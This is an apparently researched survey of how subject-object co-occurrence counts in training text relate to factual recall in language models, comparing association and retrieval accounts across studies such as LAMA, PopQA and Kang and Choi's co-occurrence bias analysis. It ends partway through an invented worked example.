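# Subject-object co-occurrence and factual recall in language models

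## Facts, co-occurrence counts and two explanations of recall

A language model recalls a fact when it produces the fact from its parameters, the numbers set during training, without consulting a document. For example, it might complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". Researchers have found that models recall facts better when the subject of a question and its answer often appear together in the training text. They have also found that some wrong answers appear with the subject more often than the right answer does. They disagree about how to explain this pattern. The model may pick whatever word is loosely associated with the subject. But a model that looks up specific facts might show the same pattern if it stores best the facts that appear most often in its training text.

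Language models are trained to predict text, so their training does not determine which explanation is correct. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words, giving each possible word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training repeats this prediction over a very large body of text. In one of the textbook's examples, "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", a good prediction of the next words requires something like knowledge of who wrote the book. But training reinforces any pattern that improves prediction, including a tendency to expect "Woolf" near that title.

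### Triples and the fill-in-the-blank test

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). To test a model, they turn the triple into a sentence and remove the object. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, credits these fill-in-the-blank queries, or cloze queries, to a 1953 paper by Taylor.

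*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test set that much later work uses. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation by hand. For example, "[S] was born in [O]" becomes "Dante was born in ___" when the subject is Dante. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, and on the main measure it scores a point if the right word comes first. Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as predicting the missing object correctly. Their facts came from four sources: birth and death details from Wikipedia (Google-RE), triples from the database Wikidata (T-REx), common-sense relations (ConceptNet) and 305 rewritten quiz-like questions (SQuAD). The T-REx part, which has 41 relations and at most 1,000 facts for each, matters most for co-occurrence.

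BERT-large, the best model of 2019, ranked the correct word first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts. BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, but most current models read only from left to right. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) therefore cuts the sentence off just before the answer and lets the model continue.

This definition of knowing can understate or overstate what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because a single template may be a poor prompt for a given model, but a model also gets full credit for a lucky guess. They ran a baseline that ignores the subject and always answers with the most common object for the relation in the test data, and it reached 22.0% on T-REx. They also warned that BERT might owe its success on the Google-RE facts to co-occurrence patterns between subjects and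 objects rather than to understanding the sentences that state those facts.

### Ranking objects by counts alone

One could try to predict a fact's object from counts alone, without a model. In a collection of N documents, let c(s) be the number that name the subject, c(o) the number that name the object, and c(s, o) the number that name both, which is the co-occurrence count. Four scores for a candidate object follow.

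- Marginal frequency: P(o) = c(o) / N
- Joint count: c(s, o), or as a probability P(s, o) = c(s, o) / N
- Co-occurrence share: P(o | s) = c(s, o) / c(s)
- Pointwise mutual information: PMI(s, o) = log₂ [ P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ] = log₂ [ P(o | s) / P(o) ]

The last of these, PMI, compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected if the two names occurred independently. A PMI of 0 means the two are equal, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected overlap. The measure dates back to Fano (1961), and *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied it to pairs of words.

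Suppose, with wholly invented counts, that a collection holds 1,000,000 documents and that 20,000 of them name Canada.

| Object | Documents naming it | Documents naming it and Canada | Co-occurrence share | PMI with Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 30,000 | 1,500 | 7.5% | 1.32 |
| Toronto | 8,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 4.64 |
| Ottawa | 2,000 | 1,600 | 8% | 5.32 |

London ranks first by marginal frequency, Toronto by joint count, and Ottawa by PMI. For a fixed subject, the co-occurrence share gives the same ranking as the joint count because it divides every count by the same c(s). The share is useful for comparing facts about different subjects. For example, 1,600 shared documents are 8% of Canada's documents, but they would be 80% for a subject that appears in only 2,000.

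PMI ranks the capital first here, but this is weak evidence in favor of the measure. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* notes that very rare words tend to get very high values. A hamlet that occurs in only one document, which also mentions Canada, would have a PMI of log₂ 50, or 5.64, and would rank above Ottawa.

If the question is about Canada's largest city instead of its capital, the correct answer changes to Toronto, but every number in the table stays the same. Ranking by joint count gives the right answer for the largest city and the wrong one for the capital, while the reverse is true of PMI. No choice of counts would fix this, because all four scores depend only on the subject and object (or the object alone), and a score that doesn't take the relation as input gives the same answer for every relation with a given subject.

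Researchers can supply the relation indirectly by restricting the candidate answers, which is easy to overlook. In one of their settings, Kang and Choi restrict the candidates to words that are correct objects of the same relation somewhere in the test set. If that list held only national capitals, it would exclude Toronto, and the joint count would pick Ottawa over London by 1,600 to 1,500. A high score for counts under such a restriction therefore does not mean that the co-occurrence counts contain the fact.

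### The association account and the retrieval account

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) ask whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" ignores the word "born" and merely chooses a place that often occurred with Obama. This is the association account, in which the model scores objects by how strongly they are associated with the subject and gives little weight to the relation. In the retrieval account, the model uses the subject and relation together to look up a specific stored object.

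| | Association account | Retrieval account |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Failure, because the link between subject and object is weak | Failure, because training gave too little practice to store the fact |
| Wrong answers | An object with a stronger link to the subject than the right one has, even where the training text states the fact often | Some plausible guess where no fact is stored; few errors on facts that the training text states often |
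| New relation, same subject | The same object as before, or one that merely suits the new relation | The object that is right for the new relation, if the model has stored that fact too |
| Inside the model | The subject largely settles the ranking, and the relation words contribute little | Subject and relation combine somewhere, and disturbing the relation signal changes the answer |

Both accounts make the prediction in the first row, so even strong evidence that rare facts fail does not favor either one. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence of this kind in *Predictable Confabulations*. They tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall rises along an S-shaped curve as models grow and as the training text covers the topic better. Size and coverage alone explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families. They interpret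 the curve as a signal-to-noise ratio, in which the signal grows with a concept's frequency and the model's capacity sets the noise floor. This interpretation fits both accounts, because a stored fact and a loose association would each need a signal strong enough to exceed the noise.

Wrong answers are weaker evidence of how a model recalls facts than they seem. A language model always ranks some word first, whether or not it has stored the fact, so a failed lookup ends in a guess. Elazar and colleagues grant that guessing is reasonable when the training text never contained the fact. For example, one might correctly guess from Enrico Fermi's name that he was born in Rome. An object that often occurs with the subject is also a sensible guess. So when the fact is rare, either mechanism can produce the errors that Kang and Choi counted, in which the model's answer co-occurs with the subject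 more often than the correct object does.

The two accounts can predict different answers when the text states a fact often but its subject appears even more often with something else. Suppose that several hundred of the 1,600 documents in the table state that Ottawa is the capital. Retrieval should then produce Ottawa, while association by joint count should produce Toronto. Association by PMI would also produce Ottawa, so the association account can fit either answer unless its defenders choose the score in advance.

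Changing the relation is the sharpest of these tests, but correct answers to both questions about Canada refute only the strict version of the association account, in which the relation has no effect on the answer. In a looser version, the model adds the strength of the object's association with the subject to the strength of its association with the relation. That model could also answer both questions correctly, if "capital" favours Ottawa enough and "largest city" favours Toronto enough.

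Crossed pairs defeat the looser version. Imagine that Ann was born in London and died in Paris, and that Bea was born in Paris and died in London. Let a(Ann) be the amount by which Ann goes with London more than with Paris, let b(born) be the same amount for the words "was born in", and so on. Four correct answers require

- a(Ann) + b(born) > 0
- a(Ann) + b(died) < 0
- a(Bea) + b(born) < 0
- a(Bea) + b(died) > 0

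Adding the first and last lines shows that the sum of all four quantities must be positive, but adding the middle two shows that the same sum must be negative, so no numbers can satisfy all four lines. A model that reliably gets such crossed pairs right must combine subject and relation in some way other than by adding up two links.

Some researchers use "co-occurrence" for a statistic that would pass even this test. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, count all three members of the triple together, so a model may learn that "Paris" goes with "France" and "capital" jointly. They use negation to distinguish this from true factual association, dividing the probability of "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" by its probability after "The capital city of France is not". A ratio close to 1 means that the model predicts "Paris" from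 the presence of "France" and "capital", regardless of the negation. They also expect a model that has learned only co-occurrence to fail on reversed questions and on questions that chain two facts. These are good tests of how far a model can use a fact it has learned, but they do not test whether it ignores the relation, because the relation is already part of the statistic.

Evidence from inside the model should be relevant to the last row of the table if the measurement is sensitive to the relation. Causal tracing corrupts a prompt and then restores single internal states to see which of them bring the answer back. Another method is to switch off parts of the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses this second method, removing the updates at the last token of the subject and then checking how many of the model's top words still count as plausible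 objects. But its list of plausible objects consists of uncommon words that often co-occur with the subject, whatever the relation. A drop on that measure therefore shows that the model has lost words associated with the subject, which both explanations predict.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) addresses the dispute more directly. It tests four open-weight models on questions whose correct answer depends on the year, and reports that attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that are sensitive to the relation causally contribute to correct answers. This favours retrieval, but of a particular kind, where the model selects among several competing facts about one subject.

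### Three things that "frequency effect" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the phrase "frequency effect", which has three possible meanings. It can mean that the model has trained on more text stating the fact, for example that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. It can mean that the model links Canada and Ottawa more strongly because it has trained on more text that names both, including hockey reports. Or it can mean that the model favors common objects in general, so it is more likely to answer any question about cities with one that is mentioned often.

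In ordinary text, the number of documents that state a fact, the subject-object co-occurrence count and the frequency of the object rise together. Pronouns and nicknames aside, a document that states that Ottawa is the capital of Canada names both, so adding 500 such documents raises all three quantities by 500. Adding 500 hockey reports that name Canada and Ottawa without saying that Ottawa is the capital raises only the co-occurrence count and the frequency of Ottawa. Adding 500 documents about the Ottawa River that never name Canada raises only the frequency of Ottawa, and lowers its PMI with Canada. A correlation between accuracy and the co-occurrence count could therefore reflect any of the three quantities.

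There is evidence that practice matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites earlier studies in which recall depends on how many times the training text presented the fact. It also cites experiments with invented facts, in which a model could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if the earlier training text had expressed it in several ways. Practice is therefore more than repetition of one sentence. Elazar and colleagues treat memorising an exact sentence as a separate heuristic, which is likely to fail on a paraphrase.

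The original LAMA results give some tentative evidence of a preference for common objects. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on facts whose object was mentioned often in the training text, but found no such positive correlation for mentions of the subject. If recall depended only on how often the model had seen each fact, one would expect it to do better on frequently mentioned subjects too, since more text about a subject should usually mean more statements of its facts. This evidence is only a correlation, and Petroni and colleagues had to reconstruct the training text because the original was not available.

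Removing practice from the training data isolates its effect more cleanly. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes continued training of an English-based model on Persian text, with and without the sentences that name the tested subjects. For relations such as occupation and languages spoken, removing those sentences lowered accuracy by only 4 to 20 points, and it stayed at 40 to 48%, above the study's floor. For place of death, accuracy was near or below the floor even with all the sentences present. Practice on those facts in Persian does not explain the remaining accuracy on occupation. The correct answers may come from guessing common occupations, or from knowledge carried over from the English text on which the model first trained.

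## Studies that compare accuracy with counts in the training text

The simplest way to look for a frequency effect is to check whether a model's accuracy rises with the co-occurrence count. Errors in the counts are hard to detect because the training text has several trillion words, too many to check by hand.

### Counting names in very large corpora

One method is entity linking, in which a program finds each mention of a person, place or thing and gives it an identifier from a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same poet. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, which started this line of research. They ran a linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each question, they chose one entity from the question and one from the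 accepted answers, and called every document that names both a "relevant document". For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that name both Dante and Florence.

Entity linkers sometimes pick the wrong entity, and choosing which entity in a question to count adds more errors. When a question named several entities, Kandpal and colleagues used the one that co-occurs most with the answer, which probably inflates the counts for long questions that name many entities. They also dropped every question with a count of zero because they suspected a linking error, so their results don't cover facts whose subject and answer never appear in the same document.

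A larger problem is that some documents name both entities without stating the fact, such as a page about Dante's exile from Florence. To see how common such documents are, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one relevant document for each. Of these, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% contained none.

Exact string search looks for the name as a sequence of characters, without using a linker. An index of the whole corpus makes this practical. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, indexed Dolma, the 11-terabyte open corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Looking up 100 entities took 20 minutes with the index and 20 hours without it. For each entity, they searched for every alias listed in Wikidata and added up the counts.

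This method misses any name that is not on the list, and it overcounts ambiguous names such as "us", a listed alias of the United States. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) therefore had GPT-4.1 discard aliases that often mean something else before they counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data. This also excludes real mentions under a discarded alias.

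A count over the whole corpus also does not show when the model trained on each document. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) instead counts co-occurrences inside the training batches, the groups of text sequences that the model processes between parameter updates. This method gives the number of co-occurrences up to any point in training. It counts two names only if they appear in the same sequence, so it may exclude pairs from a long document that was split into several sequences.

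When a model's training text is not public, researchers have to use counts from other sources. *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) measures an entity's popularity by the number of language editions it appears in, and a pair's popularity by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both entities. Using a different corpus seems to do little harm if only the ranking matters. Kandpal and colleagues compared counts for TriviaQA questions across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, with the lowest agreement between Wikipedia and the others.

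### How closely accuracy follows the count

Kandpal and colleagues compared the accuracy of two families of open models with counts from the text each family had trained on. EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models have 125 million to 20 billion parameters and trained on a corpus called the Pile. BigScience's BLOOM models have 560 million to 176 billion parameters and trained on a corpus called ROOTS, of which the researchers counted only the English part. They also tested GPT-3, but had to estimate its counts from a smaller public corpus. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each prompt gave four solved examples and then the question.

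On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on those with about ten thousand. Accuracy rose with document count in a similar way for GPT-Neo and on Natural Questions. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found the same pattern in a newer model, OLMo-1.7 7B. They tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages, and counted the documents in Dolma, the model's training text, that contain both the subject and the object of each fact. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, 0.95 at step 30,000,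 and 0.93 at step 400,000, after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The weak early correlation is hard to interpret because the counts cover the whole corpus. By step 5,000 the model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the total by step 400,000. A fact that appeared in 100 documents by step 400,000 would have appeared in about one by step 5,000. The model may have failed on such facts because it had hardly encountered them, or because it had not yet learned to store and use them. Counts within batches would help separate these explanations.

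The count predicts whether the model will recall a given fact less well than a correlation of 0.93 suggests. The probability of recall is calculated over a group of facts with similar counts, and averaging hides the variation within each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five groups of 100 facts, that the facts in each group have ten times the count of those in the group before, and that the model recalls 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 facts in them. The correlation between log count and recall is exactly 1 across the five groups, but only 0.29 across the 500 individual facts.

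Liu and colleagues had less success predicting whether the model would recall individual facts. For each language, they looked for the best cutoff count and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it and none below it. These predictions were right for 60% of facts in Spanish, 82% in English and 84% in Greek. But the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate in English.

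Many of the failed predictions were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. There were 209 of these in Arabic and 384 in Catalan, but only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of them to transfer, meaning that the model learned the fact from English text and could use it in the other language. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. However, the recalled facts were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a guess is often right. Transfer and guessing probably both contribute. Some of the failed predictions may also result from inaccurate counts, because a search for "France" and "Paris" returns English and French documents together.

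### Popularity and the relation asked about

The effect of guessing is easier to see when researchers report each relation separately. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a set of about 14,000 questions called PopQA for this purpose. They turned Wikidata triples covering 16 relations into questions, using one template per relation, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" They wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would need to look up the answer, so they measured the subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page instead of counting co-occurrences.

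The correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether each answer was right was about 0.4 for the GPT-3 model davinci-003 and about 0.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. These figures are for single questions, so they are comparable to the 0.29 in the invented example, not the 0.93 for OLMo.

Accuracy was fairly low for the director, author and occupation relations, and in the larger models it depended strongly on popularity. It was often higher for country and sport, where popularity mattered less. On country questions, accuracy showed no trend with popularity in any of the three models plotted. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models answer such questions with heuristics. A model may guess the country from the name of a person or place, and one that tends to give the most common answer has a fair chance of being right if it answers "red" to almost any question about color.

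Heuristics can even reverse the trend. In the EntityQuestions question set, the names of many obscure subjects in the "capital" relation contain the answer, as in "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", whose capital is Marseille. Accuracy on this relation was high for the least popular subjects, then fell and rose again as popularity increased. The frequency effect is therefore clearest for relations where guessing fails, and a test set with many guessable questions will understate it.

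Page views are a decent measure of popularity across the whole range but a poor one among obscure subjects. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with the number of mentions in the OLMo 3 training text for 2,000 people, places, organizations, works of art and products. The average rank correlation was 0.755, but their sample included only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type, which makes a high correlation more likely. Among the rarest entities alone, the correlation was 0.10, and for rare people it was nearly zero. PopQA's broad contrast between famous and obscure subjects should still hold, but the ordering within the obscure group may be mostly noise.

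### Rare facts in larger models

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts accurately. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy on them against the logarithm of model size. A straight line fit the results closely (R² = 0.98). By extending it, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for question answering. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters for "competitive" accuracy, which is still more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

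On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and davinci-003 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scale mostly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues cite that work but call scale highly beneficial for rare facts too. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because when accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, each equal gain requires multiplying the model's size.

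The line has an important limitation as a forecast because only the size of BLOOM varies along it, while the rest of the recipe, including the training text, stays roughly fixed. Later developers changed the text as well. The OLMo 3 corpus is about 27 terabytes, some 55 times the size of the English part of ROOTS. Not every rare fact will appear 55 times as often in it, but many should appear more often than they did in BLOOM's training text. Kandpal and colleagues expected little from larger datasets, but their example was a fivefold increase.

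More recent models also do better on rare entities than might be expected. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, compared the most frequent entities in the OLMo 2 training text with entities whose names appear in it exactly once. They had another model write a four-option question about each entity from a training passage. For a rare entity, that passage was the only place in the training text where its name appeared. The table gives accuracy without solved examples in the prompt. Its last column covers questions from RealTime QA about events after the models' release.

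| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities seen once | Gap | Events after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 points | 33.9% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 points | 38.2% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 points | 43.6% |

Blind guessing would score 25%, so the models seem to have retained a good deal from a single mention, and the gap narrows as they grow. But these scores may overstate recall. For the last column, Ye and colleagues kept only questions that none of the three models answered correctly even once without the options. The models still chose the right option more often than chance, and the largest did so about 10 points more often than the smallest. Some options must be easy to rule out without knowing the fact, and larger models seem to be better at this. This could account for much of the 15-point gain on entities seen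 once, although the comparison is rough because the questions come from different sources. Some entities counted as seen once may also have appeared more often, since exact string search misses paraphrases and unlisted names.

Ye and colleagues argue that the smaller models store more rare facts than they express. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on entities seen once from 53.6% to 63.3%. The examples gave no new information about the entities, so this is good evidence that the original score understated what the model could do. Their other evidence, from the model's internal states, is weaker. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, separated right from wrong answers about equally well for rare and frequent entities (84% and 82%), but a second method did much worse on the rare ones (76% against 91%).

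Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw the same distinction for frontier models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages and first gave the model the text of the page up to the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model completed the statement correctly in more than half of eight attempts, or if it correctly answered a direct question placed after the same text. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed a stricter test of four questions without that text, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object.

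GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, with popular facts only a few percentage points ahead of obscure ones. When the models had to recall the encoded facts from a bare question, the gap was often more than 25 points. Frontier models failed to recall 25 to 33% of all the facts when they could not reason before answering. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

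The frequency effect persists in frontier models, but in this test it mostly reflects how easily a model can produce a fact, not whether the fact left any trace. This fits the retrieval account well, provided that a model can fail to retrieve what it has stored. The result does not rule out association, because the page text that Calderon and colleagues supply has a median length of 100 words, many of which may be associated with the answer. They tried to exclude facts that one could guess from the text, but such a filter cannot remove every helpful association.

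The extrapolation from BLOOM now looks much too pessimistic as a forecast for language models in general, but the evidence is indirect. Calderon and colleagues used different questions and had no document counts, because the training text of frontier models is secret. Facts on an obscure Wikipedia page may also have far more supporting documents in a modern corpus than the rare facts in the BLOOM study, which had fewer than 100 in ROOTS. The extrapolation may still be roughly right for models trained the way BLOOM was.

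### What else rises with the count

When a subject and object often co-occur in the training text, they may be more famous, and the text may state the fact connecting them more often. The text may also word the fact in more varied ways and include more related facts, and the questions about it may be easier. Any of these differences could contribute to the correlation between co-occurrence and accuracy.

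Kandpal and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends only on how often entities appear in the training text. Accuracy rose with the number of documents naming the question's entity and with the number naming the answer. But among questions where fewer than five documents named both, neither count correlated with accuracy. They concluded that an entity's frequency matters only because frequent entities co-occur with more things. This is reasonable evidence that co-occurrence of the pair matters, but accuracy on such questions is low, which leaves little variation for any count to explain.

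He et al. provide contrary evidence by keeping the pair fixed and changing which entity comes first. They used relations that hold both ways, such as marriage. The correct answer and the number of documents naming both entities are therefore the same in either order. They asked OLMo 2 32B yes-or-no questions in both orders. For 1,005 couples with one partner mentioned at least 100,000 times in the corpus and the other at most 1,000 times, the model recognized the marriage in 70.9% of cases with the famous partner first and in 45.0% with the obscure partner first. When both partners were famous, the figures were 66.6% and 67.3%, which is not a significant difference.

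None of the simple count scores can explain this asymmetry. The joint count and pointwise mutual information are the same in both orders, and the co-occurrence share predicts the opposite of the observed result. Suppose the famous partner appears in 100,000 documents, the obscure one in 500, and both together in 100. The share is 0.1% with the famous partner as subject and 20% with the obscure one as subject, yet the model did better in the first case. He and colleagues suggest that sentences usually put the famous person first, which gives a model that reads from left to right more training in that order. Another possible explanation is that the model answers yes more readily when a question opens with a famous name. This would produce the same pattern because the accuracies cover only true statements.

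Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions with low counts are simply harder. People answering Natural Questions did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. GPT-Neo showed roughly the same trend as people when it received the right paragraph. These results rule out the possibility that rare questions are confusing or hard to answer from a text, but their answers may still be harder to guess without one. In PopQA, accuracy correlates with popularity within almost every relation, so a mix of easy and hard relations cannot be the only cause of the correlation.

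The number of times the text states the fact is much harder to separate from the co-occurrence count. Suppose that a third of the documents naming both entities state the fact, as in the sample that Kandpal and colleagues read, and that this proportion is the same for every fact. If c is the co-occurrence count, c/3 documents state the fact, and log(c/3) = log c − log 3. Replacing one count with the other would move every point on the graph by the same distance and leave the correlation unchanged, so no amount of additional data of this kind could distinguish them. The experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without the relevant documents has the same problem, because it removed statements of the fact and passing mentions together.

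A similar problem is that none of the counting methods measures how many different wordings of a fact appear in the text, or how much other information the text contains about the subject. Accuracy still correlates with how often two names appear in the same document, beyond what the fame of either name explains. Both the association account and the retrieval account predict this correlation.

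## Wrong answers that co-occur with the subject

Wrong answers may distinguish the association account from the retrieval account better than accuracy does, because they show what the model produced instead of the fact. Kang and Choi concluded from such answers that models tend to produce words that often co-occur with the subject rather than the correct answer. They call this co-occurrence bias.

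A wrong answer can co-occur with the subject for two reasons. Suppose a model answers that a footballer from Truro was born in London. London may appear in many documents about him because he played there, in which case the error reflects London's specific association with him. But London is also common in documents of every kind, so some documents about him will mention it anyway, and the model might give the same answer for any footballer. Only the first kind of error supports the association account.

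### GPT-J's errors and the counts in the Pile

Kang and Choi used the 41 relations in the T-REx part of LAMA. They dropped facts whose answer was missing from the vocabulary of any of their models, and divided the rest into 20,662 facts for finetuning (further training on a small, specific dataset) and 8,856 for testing. Their main models were GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. All four were trained on the Pile, so Kang and Choi counted the documents in the Pile that contain both the subject and each candidate object, however far apart they were. They could not count names longer than three tokens, which excluded less than 6% of the facts.

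They first measured how often the counts alone would give the right answer. When they restricted the candidates to correct objects of the same relation, picking the object with the highest joint count gave the right answer for about 60% of the test facts. GPT-J did about equally well under the same restriction.

This result shows that LAMA is a poor test of the two accounts, because a model that retrieves the fact and a model that ranks by joint count give the same answer on those 60% of facts. It doesn't show that GPT-J ranks by joint count, because if two methods each get 60% of the facts right, the facts they both get right could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of the total.

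Kang and Choi next compared each model's accuracy with the co-occurrence share of the correct object. Accuracy fell with the share in models of every size, both before and after finetuning. They repeated the comparison on part of the test set with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.5, using the Pile in place of the models' unpublished training text. The larger models were more accurate overall but, as in the corpus studies, still did worse on facts with a low share. Kang and Choi analyzed wrong answers only for GPT-J.

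They give five examples, with the number of Pile documents that name each object together with the subject.

| Fact tested | GPT-J's answer | Right object |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | London (246) | Detroit (19) |
| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | France (3,420) | Belgium (87) |
| Place of death of Yutaka Abe | Tokyo (43) | Kyoto (14) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google (5,167) | Nokia (1,744) |
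| Location of Were Ilu | Israel (254) | Ethiopia (129) |

In all five, the wrong answer is probably also the more common word in English text, so a model that ignored the subject and favored common objects could have made the same errors. Some counts are also doubtful. Many people are called Tim Mitchell, and the 246 documents that contain both that name and "London" may be about several of them. Kang and Choi also removed very common words from names before counting. "Were" is such a word, so the figures for the Ethiopian district of Were Ilu may be counts of documents that contain "Ilu".

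In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. In the other 62%, the right answer co-occurred with the subject at least as often as the wrong one. A model that ranked candidates by joint count would make these errors only when the counts were tied. The strict joint-count version of the association account therefore fails to explain most of GPT-J's errors, although a version that uses another score might hold.

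### Why the rate rises as the right object becomes rarer

Kang and Choi emphasized more how the 38% varies. They sorted the failures by the frequency of the right object and found that the rate rose from 0% in the highest-frequency bin to 95% in the lowest. They concluded that co-occurrence bias is a greater problem for rare facts.

Kang and Choi explain on their project page that these are bins of conditional probability, here the right object's co-occurrence share. They label the bins 1/1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 0. Each label appears to be the bin's lower edge, based on the average share in each bin. The table combines their error rates with the average shares they report for the right and wrong objects.

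| Share of the right object | Average share, right object | Average share, GPT-J's answer | Failures where GPT-J's answer co-occurs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% |
| Below 1/64 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |
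| All failures | 0.46 | 0.35 | 38% |

The first row has to be 0% because when the right object appears in every document that names the subject, no other object can appear in more of them. This is always the case when the subject's name contains the answer, as with the Apple Watch, which Apple makes.

In the lower rows, where the right object's share is smaller, more rivals can exceed it. Suppose a document naming the subject also names m rival candidates on average. The rivals' co-occurrence shares then add up to m, so fewer than m/t of them can have a share above t. With m = 2, at most three rivals can exceed a right object whose share is 1/2, but as many as 127 can exceed one whose share is 1/64. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to count as "biased" in the lower rows, however it was chosen.

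The averages in the table suggest that this explains most of the gradient. GPT-J's wrong answers have similar shares in every row, and they co-occur with the subject somewhat less when the fact is rare (0.26) than when it is common (0.42). If their shares had exactly the same distribution in every row, the last column would trace out that distribution, with 15% of wrong answers having a share above 0.72, 42% above 0.37, and so on. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average share of 0.34, close to the 0.35 that Kang and Choi report over all failures. So the figures are close to what one would get by comparing the same set of wrong answers with a threshold that falls from row to row.

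An average share of 0.35 means that GPT-J's wrong answer appears in about a third of the documents naming the subject. Whether this is high depends on the shares of the candidates that GPT-J did not choose. Those could also be high, because some documents in the Pile are very long, and words such as "France" and "English" appear in many of them.

### The rate to expect without any co-occurrence bias

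An invented example shows how large the expected rate can be. A footballer appears in 100 documents, and six cities are candidates for his birthplace. The second column gives each city's share of all mentions of the six cities in the corpus. The last two columns give the proportion of wrong answers that would count as biased if the city in that row were the right answer. In one, the model picks a wrong city at random, and in the other, it picks one in proportion to its general popularity.

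| Right answer | General popularity | Documents with the player | Biased, random errors | Biased, errors by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 50% | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Leeds | 10% | 30 | 20% | 56% |
| Paris | 25% | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Turin | 8% | 8 | 60% | 92% |
| Ghent | 5% | 4 | 80% | 98% |
| Truro | 2% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

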